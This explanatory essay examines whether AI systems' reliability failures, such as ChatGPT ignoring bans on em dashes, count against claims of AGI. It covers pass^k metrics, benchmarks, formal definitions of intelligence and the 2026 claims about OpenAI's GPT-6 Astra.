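# The gap between AGI, superintelligence and reliable AI: what current systems can and cannot reliably do

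## The em dash complaint and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive domain. AI companies say that AGI has arrived or is near and that superintelligence will follow. Yet the language models they sell, which are programs that continue a text one small piece at a time, still fail at some requests that a schoolchild could carry out. People disagree about how much these failures count against the companies' claims. One of the better-known exchanges on this question was about the em dash.

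In November 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced on X that ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes (long dashes that can replace commas, colons or brackets) if a user banned them in the custom instructions, a settings field whose text the product attaches to every conversation. He wrote that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" and called this a small but happy win. As Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out, OpenAI had just released GPT-5.1, which it promoted as better at following instructions. The company's own post on Threads, translated in heise online's *Sam Altman*, made the weaker claim that ChatGPT had become better at avoiding the dash if the custom instructions asked for it.

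Users had complained for months. In one thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, a customer described putting the ban into the instructions and into a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose) and seeing the dashes return a minute later. A contributor to *Cannot get responses to not include dashes and em dashes* counted more than 20 reminders in a single session. In *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, one person reported that ChatGPT kept confirming the rule and kept breaking it in the same conversation, and another had selected a sentence with a dash in it, asked for the dash to go, and got a dash back. Some people had better luck. One had found a wording that worked most of the time. Another posted a tiny trial: two essays with no special prompt contained five and eight dashes,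 and two essays from a prompt about a student who would fail over a single dash contained none. (The two prompts went to differently named versions of ChatGPT, which rather spoils the comparison.)

The announcement did not end the complaints. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) quoted a user who had told ChatGPT to stop using em dashes and got one in the reply, and Gizmodo found others posting similar results under Altman's message. A screenshot can disprove a claim that the failure never happens, but these posts do not show how often it does, because people who post on a forum are the ones with something to complain about.

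The technology site Ars Technica argued from the small win that AGI might well be further away than the industry says, because OpenAI, the most valuable AI company in the world, had spent years failing to control a punctuation mark. Gizmodo joked about much the same contrast, and added that OpenAI had given each user a way to turn the dash off rather than teaching the model to use it well or sparingly.

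That argument combines a factual premise (the company cannot control something simple) with an inference from the premise to AGI. The inference depends on how much dependability a definition of AGI demands. The premise is outdated, at least for dashes. In February and March 2026, an independent researcher, Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked several models for essays, first without restrictions and then with the line "Do not use em dashes" added to a ban on other formatting. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model older than Altman's announcement, went from 11.51 dashes per 1,000 words to 3.86, still above the average of 3.23 in eight essays by human writers. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, went from 8.66 to 1.57. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, went to zero. The preprint has one author and small samples. It also used the models through their API, so it tests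 something close to Altman's claim but not ChatGPT's custom instructions themselves.

Default habits have changed as well. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports a test in which the marketing agency Graphite gave models one fixed prompt that didn't mention dashes. Graphite counted 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words from Claude Opus 5.5, or about one in 67,000 words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was also well below the human rate. These counts are hard to reconcile with the view of the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal, interviewed in June for *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026), that the default behaviour had hardly changed. But a low default rate doesn't show that a model follows instructions, which can only be tested by giving it an instruction and counting the dashes.

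### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws a token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end.

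Ocal, in Drucker, compares a language model to the row of suggestions above a phone keyboard. If half of all sentences beginning "Tomorrow I will go to the" continue with "gym", 30% with "store" and 15% with "hospital", the phone offers those three words. A language model with the same probabilities would sample one word, writing "gym" about half the time. The comparison undersells a large model in one respect, because the model computes its probabilities from the whole preceding text, including the user's request, rather than looking up how often a sentence has ended in a certain way.

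So the same request can produce different answers on different occasions, and a single success or failure is weak evidence about the next attempt. It also means that a custom instruction is more text for the model to condition on. It shifts the probabilities, ideally a long way, but nothing in the drawing step strikes the dash from the vocabulary, which is why a ban can fail at all. (A programmer could delete every em dash from the finished answer with a line of ordinary code. That would make the product dependable on this point and leave the model as it was.)

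Forum users were most annoyed when the model agreed to stop using em dashes and then immediately used them again. This is less strange given how the model generates text. "Understood, no more em dashes" is a likely reply to a complaint, and the model samples it, then samples the next paragraph in the same way. When one user complained yet again, ChatGPT produced a fluent explanation about style guides and its training. That explanation is poor evidence about the cause, because the model had no access to a record of its training.

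The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, the developer adjusts the model to predict a huge body of text. In the second, often called post-training, the developer adjusts it again towards answers that people rate highly. Freeburg argues that the first stage gives the model a tendency to use dashes and the second determines how strong that tendency becomes. He notes that Altman had acknowledged increasing ChatGPT's use of dashes because users liked them. If that is right, the habit was partly a product decision, and OpenAI's difficulty was in making exceptions to it on request.

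### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

An agent is a language model that works through many steps and acts with tools such as a browser, files or email. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory and standing instructions. For example, when the model writes a request to look up an order, the harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A better harness can raise an agent's score with no change to the model, so any agent's score measures the model and harness together.

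A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. For plain questions the method can be an answer key, but testing agents requires a more elaborate set-up. *τ-bench*, a customer service test that Yao and colleagues published in 2024, is a good example because much later work on reliability builds on it. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task specifies a customer with an identity, a history and a goal, such as moving a flight to an earlier departure. A second language model plays the customer. The agent must talk to the customer, use the airline's or shop's tools, and follow its policies.

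Scoring then depends on what the agent did, which may differ from what it wrote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates the transcript of a trial (the full record of messages and actions) from its outcome (the state of the environment at the end), and calls the scoring logic a grader. An agent may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the grader should check the database for a reservation. Engineers also use "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the tests and records the results, which is separate from the harness that the agent works in.

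Because the model draws its tokens at random, one run per task gives a noisy result. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers to run batches and watch the pass rate over time, and not to delay a software change because of a single failed run.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently it does those things across repeated runs, rewordings and changed conditions. GPT-4.1 could produce a paragraph without an em dash, but by Freeburg's count it could not keep this up over a set of essays. Nearly all the forum complaints were about reliability. So are many disputes about what AI "can" do, where one person is right that it has worked and another is right that it has failed.

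Researchers put numbers on the difference by running each task several times and counting in one of three ways.

- **pass@1** is the share of single attempts that succeed.
- **pass@k** is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed.

pass@k comes from work on code generation, where a programmer can let the model try many times and keep whichever program passes the tests. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, in which every customer gets one attempt and every attempt matters.

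Let p be the chance that a system succeeds at a given task on one attempt, and assume that repeated attempts at it are independent. Then pass@1 is the average of p over all tasks, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k. All three are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

Testers can't observe p directly, so they run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four runs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^4 on that task is 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

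Suppose two models both score 95% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Model A has a 95% chance of passing each task, and its failures are independent. Model B always passes the same 95 tasks and always fails the other five.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | over 99.9% | 81% | 36% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A table of single-attempt scores would rank the two models equally, but they suit different users. Model A is better for someone who can check the answers, because a second or third try nearly always succeeds after a failure. It is a problem for someone who cannot check them, because it can fail any task, including one it got right the day before. Once users know which five tasks Model B fails, they can trust it with the rest. Until then, they are no better off on the first attempt than with Model A.

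Models A and B are the two extremes. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when every task is equally uncertain and highest when every task is all or nothing, so a model with a 95% pass@1 must have a pass^4 between 81% and 95%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that on the shop tasks of *τ-bench*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. (The paper labels the second figure pass@8, which cannot be right, since pass@8 is never lower than pass@1.) The second figure would have been about 2% if every task had been equally uncertain, and 61% if every task had been all or nothing. The actual result falls in between because GPT-4o did a good number of tasks dependably and many more on only some runs.

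*CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the computed results of published research, shows a similar pattern with lower scores. An agent built on GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 22.22% on the hardest version and a pass^3 of 8.89%. Its pass^3 would have been about 1% if every task had the same independent chance of success on each run, and about 22% if the agent had solved the same tasks every time. Both results are too old to show what AI can do now, but the same arithmetic applies to any later model.

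pass^k has its limits. It is an average over tasks, and as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out, it does not show how consistency changes on individual tasks: an update can steady some and unsettle others while the total barely moves. It also covers only repetition of the same task. A system might pass the same request eight times out of eight and fail when a user words it differently, and finding that out takes a separate test.

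Taken literally, Altman's "does what it's supposed to do" is a claim about pass^k for a very large k, because ChatGPT answers so many requests. OpenAI's "better" is a claim about pass@1. The public counts of dashes can't test either claim, because a rate per 1,000 words doesn't give the share of answers that contained no dash. GPT-4.1's rate of 3.86 could mean about four dashes in every 1,000-word essay, or about forty in one such essay out of ten and none in the rest.

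Researchers have several kinds of evidence about current systems. Theory can explain why a system that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Tests of the hardest problems show the most that systems can do, while tests of simple questions and instructions can reveal gaps in their abilities. To learn whether systems can keep succeeding over many steps, researchers have to run agents on whole tasks more than once. Observing systems in use shows which failures affect real people, but seldom how often. Researchers use field studies and surveys to learn how the systems change people's work and how far users trust them.

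## What definitions of AGI and superintelligence require

Whether failing to follow an instruction counts against a system being AGI depends on how AGI is defined, and no definition is generally accepted. Researchers and companies have defined it by the work a system can do, the reward it can collect, how efficiently it learns, and where it would rank among people. Hardly any of these definitions mention reliability, but they tend to require it indirectly, through a word like "autonomous" or through how they combine scores.

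AGI was once a niche term, used by a small group of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when most of their colleagues thought the idea was absurd. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* distinguishes generality (how many kinds of task a system can attempt) from level (how well it does them). A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models could attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defines AGI by generality alone, so a model that often fails to follow instructions could still qualify. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

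### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, interprets this to mean that the system must be capable across many kinds of work and do the work without a person directing every step.

The charter doesn't mention reliability, but an unreliable system would struggle to meet either condition. Suppose a system prepares a company's accounts and an accountant has to check every figure because one in fifty is wrong. The system saves her some typing, but it is hardly autonomous. Nor does it clearly outperform her, since an employer comparing the two would subtract the cost of finding and fixing the mistakes. However, the charter requires a system to outperform humans only at "most" work, so it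 could be very bad at a large minority of jobs and still qualify. A habit such as overusing em dashes would matter only if it made the work worse.

OpenAI's charter does not say whether "most economically valuable work" should be measured in hours, wages, tasks or occupations. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, noted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The threshold could therefore move with no change in the AI.

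OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, describing AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. The wording also drops autonomy and work, the parts of the charter's definition that brought in reliability. Because people often call someone smart even when their work is erratic, the looser definition does not clearly require reliability. More recently, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that AGI features less in the principles Altman published in April 2026 than in the charter.

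Testing a system against the charter would require comparing it with working people across many occupations. In 2025 OpenAI built such a test, GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. But the tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for its flagship model, include no GDPval score. The closest results there are 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. Neither result is listed with a human score, so they can't show whether Astra outperforms people.

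One result on the launch page allows a rough estimate of reliability. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt (pass@1) and 99.2% within four attempts (pass@4). If the attempts were independent, these figures imply that Astra would solve between about 61% and 74% of the tasks on all four attempts (pass^4). Pass^4 is the figure that matters for a highly autonomous system, but the launch page doesn't give it.

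### Two formal measures of intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent acts, the environment responds with observations and rewards, and the agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. The symbol π stands for the agent's way of choosing actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale that stops at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight.

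Υ is thus a weighted average of expected rewards, up to a constant factor, and an expected reward does not measure spread. Suppose that, in an environment that rewards a finished report, one agent always hands in work that receives 0.95, while another hands in perfect work 95% of the time and receives nothing otherwise. V is 0.95 for both agents, so this environment adds the same amount to Υ for each. Legg and Hutter include no separate penalty for inconsistency.

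However, an environment can itself penalize mistakes. For example, an agent might earn an equal payment for each of 20 rounds in which it follows a rule, but nothing from its first violation onward. An agent with a 95% chance of following the rule in each round can expect about 61% of the money, while one that always follows it gets the full amount. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite Legg and Hutter as putting robustness and generalization at the core of intelligence. This is clearly right about generalization, since the sum in Legg and Hutter's definition covers every computable environment, but robustness counts only as far as the rewards depend on it.

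An agent loses most by failing in the simplest environments, where "simple" means that a short program can describe the environment. An environment that contains a user, an essay and the English language is enormously complex by that standard, even if a child could follow the instruction. Failing there lowers the agent's score very little, so the weights give little support to critics who point to today's AI failing at tasks people find easy. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter also set no score at which an agent becomes generally intelligent, so anyone using the measure to decide whether AGI has arrived has to add a threshold.

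François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objected to measures of skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can buy skill at any particular task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, so a high score may reveal more about the developer's budget than about the system. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula takes each task at which the system reaches a set level of skill and averages

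difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

over the tasks. A system scores highly if it masters something quite unlike what it has seen, starting from little knowledge and after little practice.

Chollet's definition accounts for reliability through the required level of skill, which the tester chooses. Under this definition, the em dash complaints matter more as evidence of a failure to learn than for any single dash. The user who counted more than 20 reminders in one session saw ChatGPT get a lot of feedback on a very small skill and fail to learn it. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, has a similar complaint on a larger scale. He says a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's models and would have read far less than a person has.

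Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of these tests, although its score depended heavily on the harness. Information Age reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this progress towards generalisation and said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told the magazine that the test covers one part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

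### Ranking systems against people

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. The grid classifies systems by their performance and by whether they are narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance compared with people |
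|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 "emerging AGI", so by their definition a weak form of AGI existed three years before Astra. Many people who use the term "AGI" today probably mean something closer to "competent" or "expert" AGI.

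The grid in "Levels of AGI" has no separate axis for reliability, but the paper does take recurring failures into account. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in its narrow field, but not virtuoso, because the model drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. The paper gives no rule for a system that does expert work on one run and produces nonsense on the next. Testers could assign the same model three different levels depending on whether they average its runs, take the best or take the worst.

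*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it borrows ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to design intelligence tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each ability is worth ten points, divided among narrower tests, and a system must score 100% in total to count as AGI.

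GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% by this method, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Those scores are over a year old, so we cannot infer from them where Astra stands, but they show how a total can hide a serious weakness. A model could reach 90% while remembering nothing from one day to the next, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would be badly impaired whatever its total.

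Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite this paper for the view that dependable generalization is essential to AGI. The paper's scoring rewards dependable generalization only in places. Some of the points for memory retrieval depend on not making up facts, and the paper advises testers to reword questions to check whether a good result holds. But the ten scores mainly measure what a model can do. A model that broke one formatting rule in twenty might lose a fraction of a point or nothing.

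### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term widely known, defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing.

Bostrom doesn't list reliability as a requirement either, but his definition is hard to satisfy without it. In bookkeeping, proofreading or air traffic control, most of the skill lies in avoiding mistakes, so a system that made more of them than a competent person would not match human performance, let alone greatly exceed it. Because the definition covers "virtually all" fields rather than every field, a system could meet it despite a few isolated weaknesses, but not if it were generally prone to mistakes.

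OpenAI's leaders have used a lower bar than "virtually all" domains. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) described superintelligence as future AI dramatically more capable than even AGI, and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains.

On 30 November 2026 the company made a more measurable proposal, calling for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company's closest approximation to a model's IQ is perplexity, which it would use alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave a probability of one in ten to every token that actually came next would have a perplexity of 10. This too is an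 average over a very large number of tokens. Post-training can make a model much better at following instructions without making it any better at predicting text, so perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model will follow instructions.

### What people claimed in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman, the company's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him at greater length. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and guessed that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to about this model.

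When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Months earlier, in an interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), Brockman had still described AGI as something that text models would reach.

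News reports disagreed about whether the AGI claim came from OpenAI or from Brockman. The headlines of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributed the "AGI era" claim to the company, but the Axios article presented it as Brockman's personal belief and added that he left users to decide. Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) also attributed the claim to Brockman. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI, and Business Standard found no formal claim in the launch materials.

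The launch page supports the more cautious reports. In its Filipino edition, OpenAI calls Astra the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world, but "AGI" appears only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. So the claim that AGI had arrived was Brockman's own. Still, he made it as OpenAI's president, in his closing line at the company's own event, which helps explain the headlines.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post on X, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. He gave no definition. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 were coming online. Huang had already announced in March that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Between the two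 announcements, he said that AGI doesn't matter, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast that Information Age quoted. On 2 November, at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, he said that the best scientists were still mostly ahead of AI when the year began, but "now it's mostly smarter than them". He added that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts of" white-collar jobs. The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reports both conference remarks. The Bulgarian site Dir.bg noted in *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* that he offered no concrete evidence.

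Altman's statement about jobs is modest compared with the charter, since being mostly able to do many parts of a job is far from outperforming people at most work. His statement about scientists is bolder because it concerns the best people, and it sounds closer to superintelligence than to AGI. But a system that is "mostly smarter" could still fail in many simple ways, and the statement covers science rather than virtually all domains. By December he was talking about models that OpenAI has yet to release. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports his prediction that they will be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

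### The exchange in *Nature* and "jagged AGI"

Academics had been arguing over the same question since early 2026, when Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego wrote in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They devote much of their case to rejecting requirements for general intelligence. It doesn't require perfection, they argue, because no human is perfect, or universal competence, because nobody is good at everything. Nor, they say, does an intelligent system have to resemble humans or surpass them. Once these requirements are dropped, they think current models qualify because they hold conversations that judges cannot tell from a person's, solve hard problems in mathematics and are useful across many subjects. They answer the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories and biases too.

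Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered in *Nature*, and they make roughly two arguments in their longer version. One is that high test scores are possible without general intelligence, even though general intelligence would presumably produce them. Developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or very similar data, and the resulting systems may do worse in real settings that differ only a little from the test. Chatbots passed versions of the Turing test years ago by exploiting the judges' gullibility.

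They also argue that two systems can give the same answers through different mechanisms. Researchers once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could do it with new photographs too, but this doesn't show that they reason as we do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts.

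The argument about evidence is stronger than the argument about mechanism and doesn't depend on it. A system that was dependable on new tasks, under changed wording and over many attempts would have the robust competence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for, however it worked inside. Morris and colleagues had explicitly chosen to judge capabilities, not process. The news study is most persuasive about behaviour, because confidence on thin evidence is a fault that shows in the answers.

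Some of the economic evidence in the reply is weaker. The reply cites estimates from 2023 of how few workplace tasks AI could handle, but these are too old to count against 2026 models. It also cites a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but a forecast cannot show what systems lack today.

Chen and colleagues are right that perfection is too much to ask, and it would be odd to deny someone general intelligence because she knows no number theory. Their argument is weaker for tasks that nearly everybody can do. Expertise varies widely, but almost any literate adult can leave out a punctuation mark when asked. Failing at specialist tasks is no objection to calling a system AGI, but frequently failing at tasks all literate adults can do may well be, and the fact that nobody is perfect doesn't answer that objection. Answering it would require knowing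 how often people and AI systems each fail at these tasks.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, offered a compromise in April 2025 by calling the best models of the time "jagged AGI". He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that finding out where to trust them often takes human expertise. His example was OpenAI's o3, which could carry out a long piece of business research from one short request but incorrectly answered an altered version of a well-known riddle.

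The phrase describes the models well, but as a definition it drops the older requirement that a general system be able to cope with unfamiliar tasks. The owner of a jagged system therefore needs to know where it is weak, and somebody has to work this out again for every new model.

### The argument from simple failures

Ars Technica's reasoning about the em dash, which many people have used with other examples, can now be laid out in steps.

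1. The system fails at an instruction that almost anyone could follow.
2. A system that fails at such instructions is not AGI.
3. So the system is not AGI.
4. If a system still fails at something so simple, the work that remains will take a long time.
5. So AGI is far off.

Some people stop at step 3. Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He gave this as a reason to doubt that Astra has matched all human cognitive capabilities, but drew no conclusion about dates.

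Step 2 carries most of the weight, and whether it is true depends on the definition.

| Definition | Does one simple failure rule out AGI? |
|---|---|
| Matching all human cognitive capabilities | Yes, if the system really lacks the capability |
| OpenAI's charter | Only if such failures stop it from outperforming people, or from working alone, across most work |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | No |
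| Legg and Hutter | No: it lowers the score slightly, and there is no threshold |
| Chollet | No, though failure to learn from repeated correction counts against it |
| *Levels of AGI* | No: the level depends on most tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Only if the failure costs points on one of the tests, since AGI requires full marks |
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas) | No |

A single failure rules out AGI only on the most demanding reading, and only if the system really can't do the task. GPT-4.1's trouble with dashes was a defect of reliability, so it wouldn't count under a definition based only on what a system can do. Under the charter, a pattern of such defects could well rule out AGI, because people would have to supervise the work. Such a pattern could well rule out Bostrom's superintelligence too, since the bar for that is higher.

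If one failure at an easy instruction ruled out general intelligence, as in the simple form of step 2, people wouldn't have it either. They forget attachments, misread forms and write the wrong year in January. The premise has to be something like "a system is not AGI if it fails at easy instructions much more often than people do, over a wide range of them." That is reasonable, but step 1 then needs failure rates for both the system and people on the same instructions, and a screenshot provides neither. The human essays in Freeburg's study show only how many dashes people normally use, so they can't be used to measure how well people follow an instruction to avoid them.

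The failures people hear about are also a selected sample, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and the strangest failures are shared most widely. With that many users, someone would find an embarrassing mistake in any system, even one more careful than a good secretary. Walsh probably won't have to eat his hat, but the same would have been true with a very wide range of systems.

Comparing error rates would miss other differences between human and machine mistakes. People usually notice their mistakes or accept a correction, and the correction lasts. ChatGPT's users complained that their corrections didn't last. Different people also make different mistakes, so a colleague can catch them, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a second copy may well miss the first one's mistakes. A critic could fairly argue that a model with a human error rate would still be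 less dependable than a human team. That argument depends on the kinds of errors and what happens after them, and it needs much more evidence than one broken rule.

Step 4 is the weakest. It judges how far the system has to go by how simple the task is, but a task that is simple for people may be awkward for a language model for reasons that have little to do with its general ability. How long a fault lasts also depends on whether the developer tries to fix it. Within about four months of Altman's announcement, Freeburg found two newer models that always followed the instruction not to use dashes. The original failure wasn't much evidence that AGI was far off, because if it had been, fixing it should have brought AGI closer. Hardly anyone would accept that, since a developer can train a model out of one bad habit and leave everything else as it was.

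A failure is evidence that AGI is distant only to the extent that the failure is more likely if AGI is distant than if it is near. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing some ridiculous failure would be 95% if AGI were twenty years away and 80% if it were three years away. Seeing one should then multiply the odds in favour of the longer wait by 95/80, or about 1.2, which would turn even odds into 54 to 46. Current systems' abilities are so uneven that 80% may be too low, in which case the shift would be smaller.

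A weakness that persisted through several generations of models, despite developers' hard work on it, would be better evidence. Long-term memory storage may be an example, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, though they were released more than two years apart. Over the same period, however, the score for reasoning on new problems rose from zero to seven out of ten.

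## Why a model that can do a task sometimes fails it

GPT-4.1 could write a paragraph without an em dash, but not a whole set of essays. This is partly because a ban only makes the dash less likely at each point where one would fit, and a long text has many such points.

Suppose a model is told not to use em dashes, and a page has 40 places where one could go. If the model avoids the dash with probability 0.99 at each place, and the outcomes are independent, the whole page has no em dashes with probability 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about one page in three breaks the rule. To get 99 pages out of 100 right, the model would have to avoid the dash with probability 0.99975 at each place, a failure rate about 40 times lower.

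### Instructions and habits

An instruction only shifts a model's probabilities, so the model may still produce what the instruction forbids. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a model that gives every string a positive probability will produce false strings with positive probability. The same is true of strings containing dashes. But that probability can be as low as one in a billion, and an instruction that fails so rarely is binding for practical purposes. Freeburg's counts of zero for two newer models suggest that training can make the failure rate very low, though his samples were too small to determine how low.

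The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. A model's earlier output influences what it writes next, so one dash may well make another more likely, and failures would then cluster. With 40 places where a dash could appear and a failure rate of 1% at each, the average is 0.4 dashes per page. If one page in ten had four dashes and the rest had none, the average would be the same, but 90% of pages would be clean. The 67% is therefore an illustration, and the actual share of clean pages could be higher or lower with the same average.

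Post-training, which steers a model towards answers that people rate highly, can create habits that work against an instruction. In a common textbook version, the developer also penalizes the model for moving too far from its pretrained state, and the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(rating/β)

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. If raters tend to like answers with dashes, training multiplies up the probability of such answers for everybody. A user who dislikes dashes has to pull it down again with a sentence in the prompt.

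Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a ban on dashes divides the odds of a dash by 100 at each place where one could go. If the habit had made a dash as likely as not, the ban reduces its probability to about 1%, and 67% of pages with 40 such places contain no dashes. If the habit was weaker, with odds of one to 20, the same ban leaves 98% of those pages without dashes. Two models could therefore respond equally strongly to the instruction and still differ a great deal in how often they break it.

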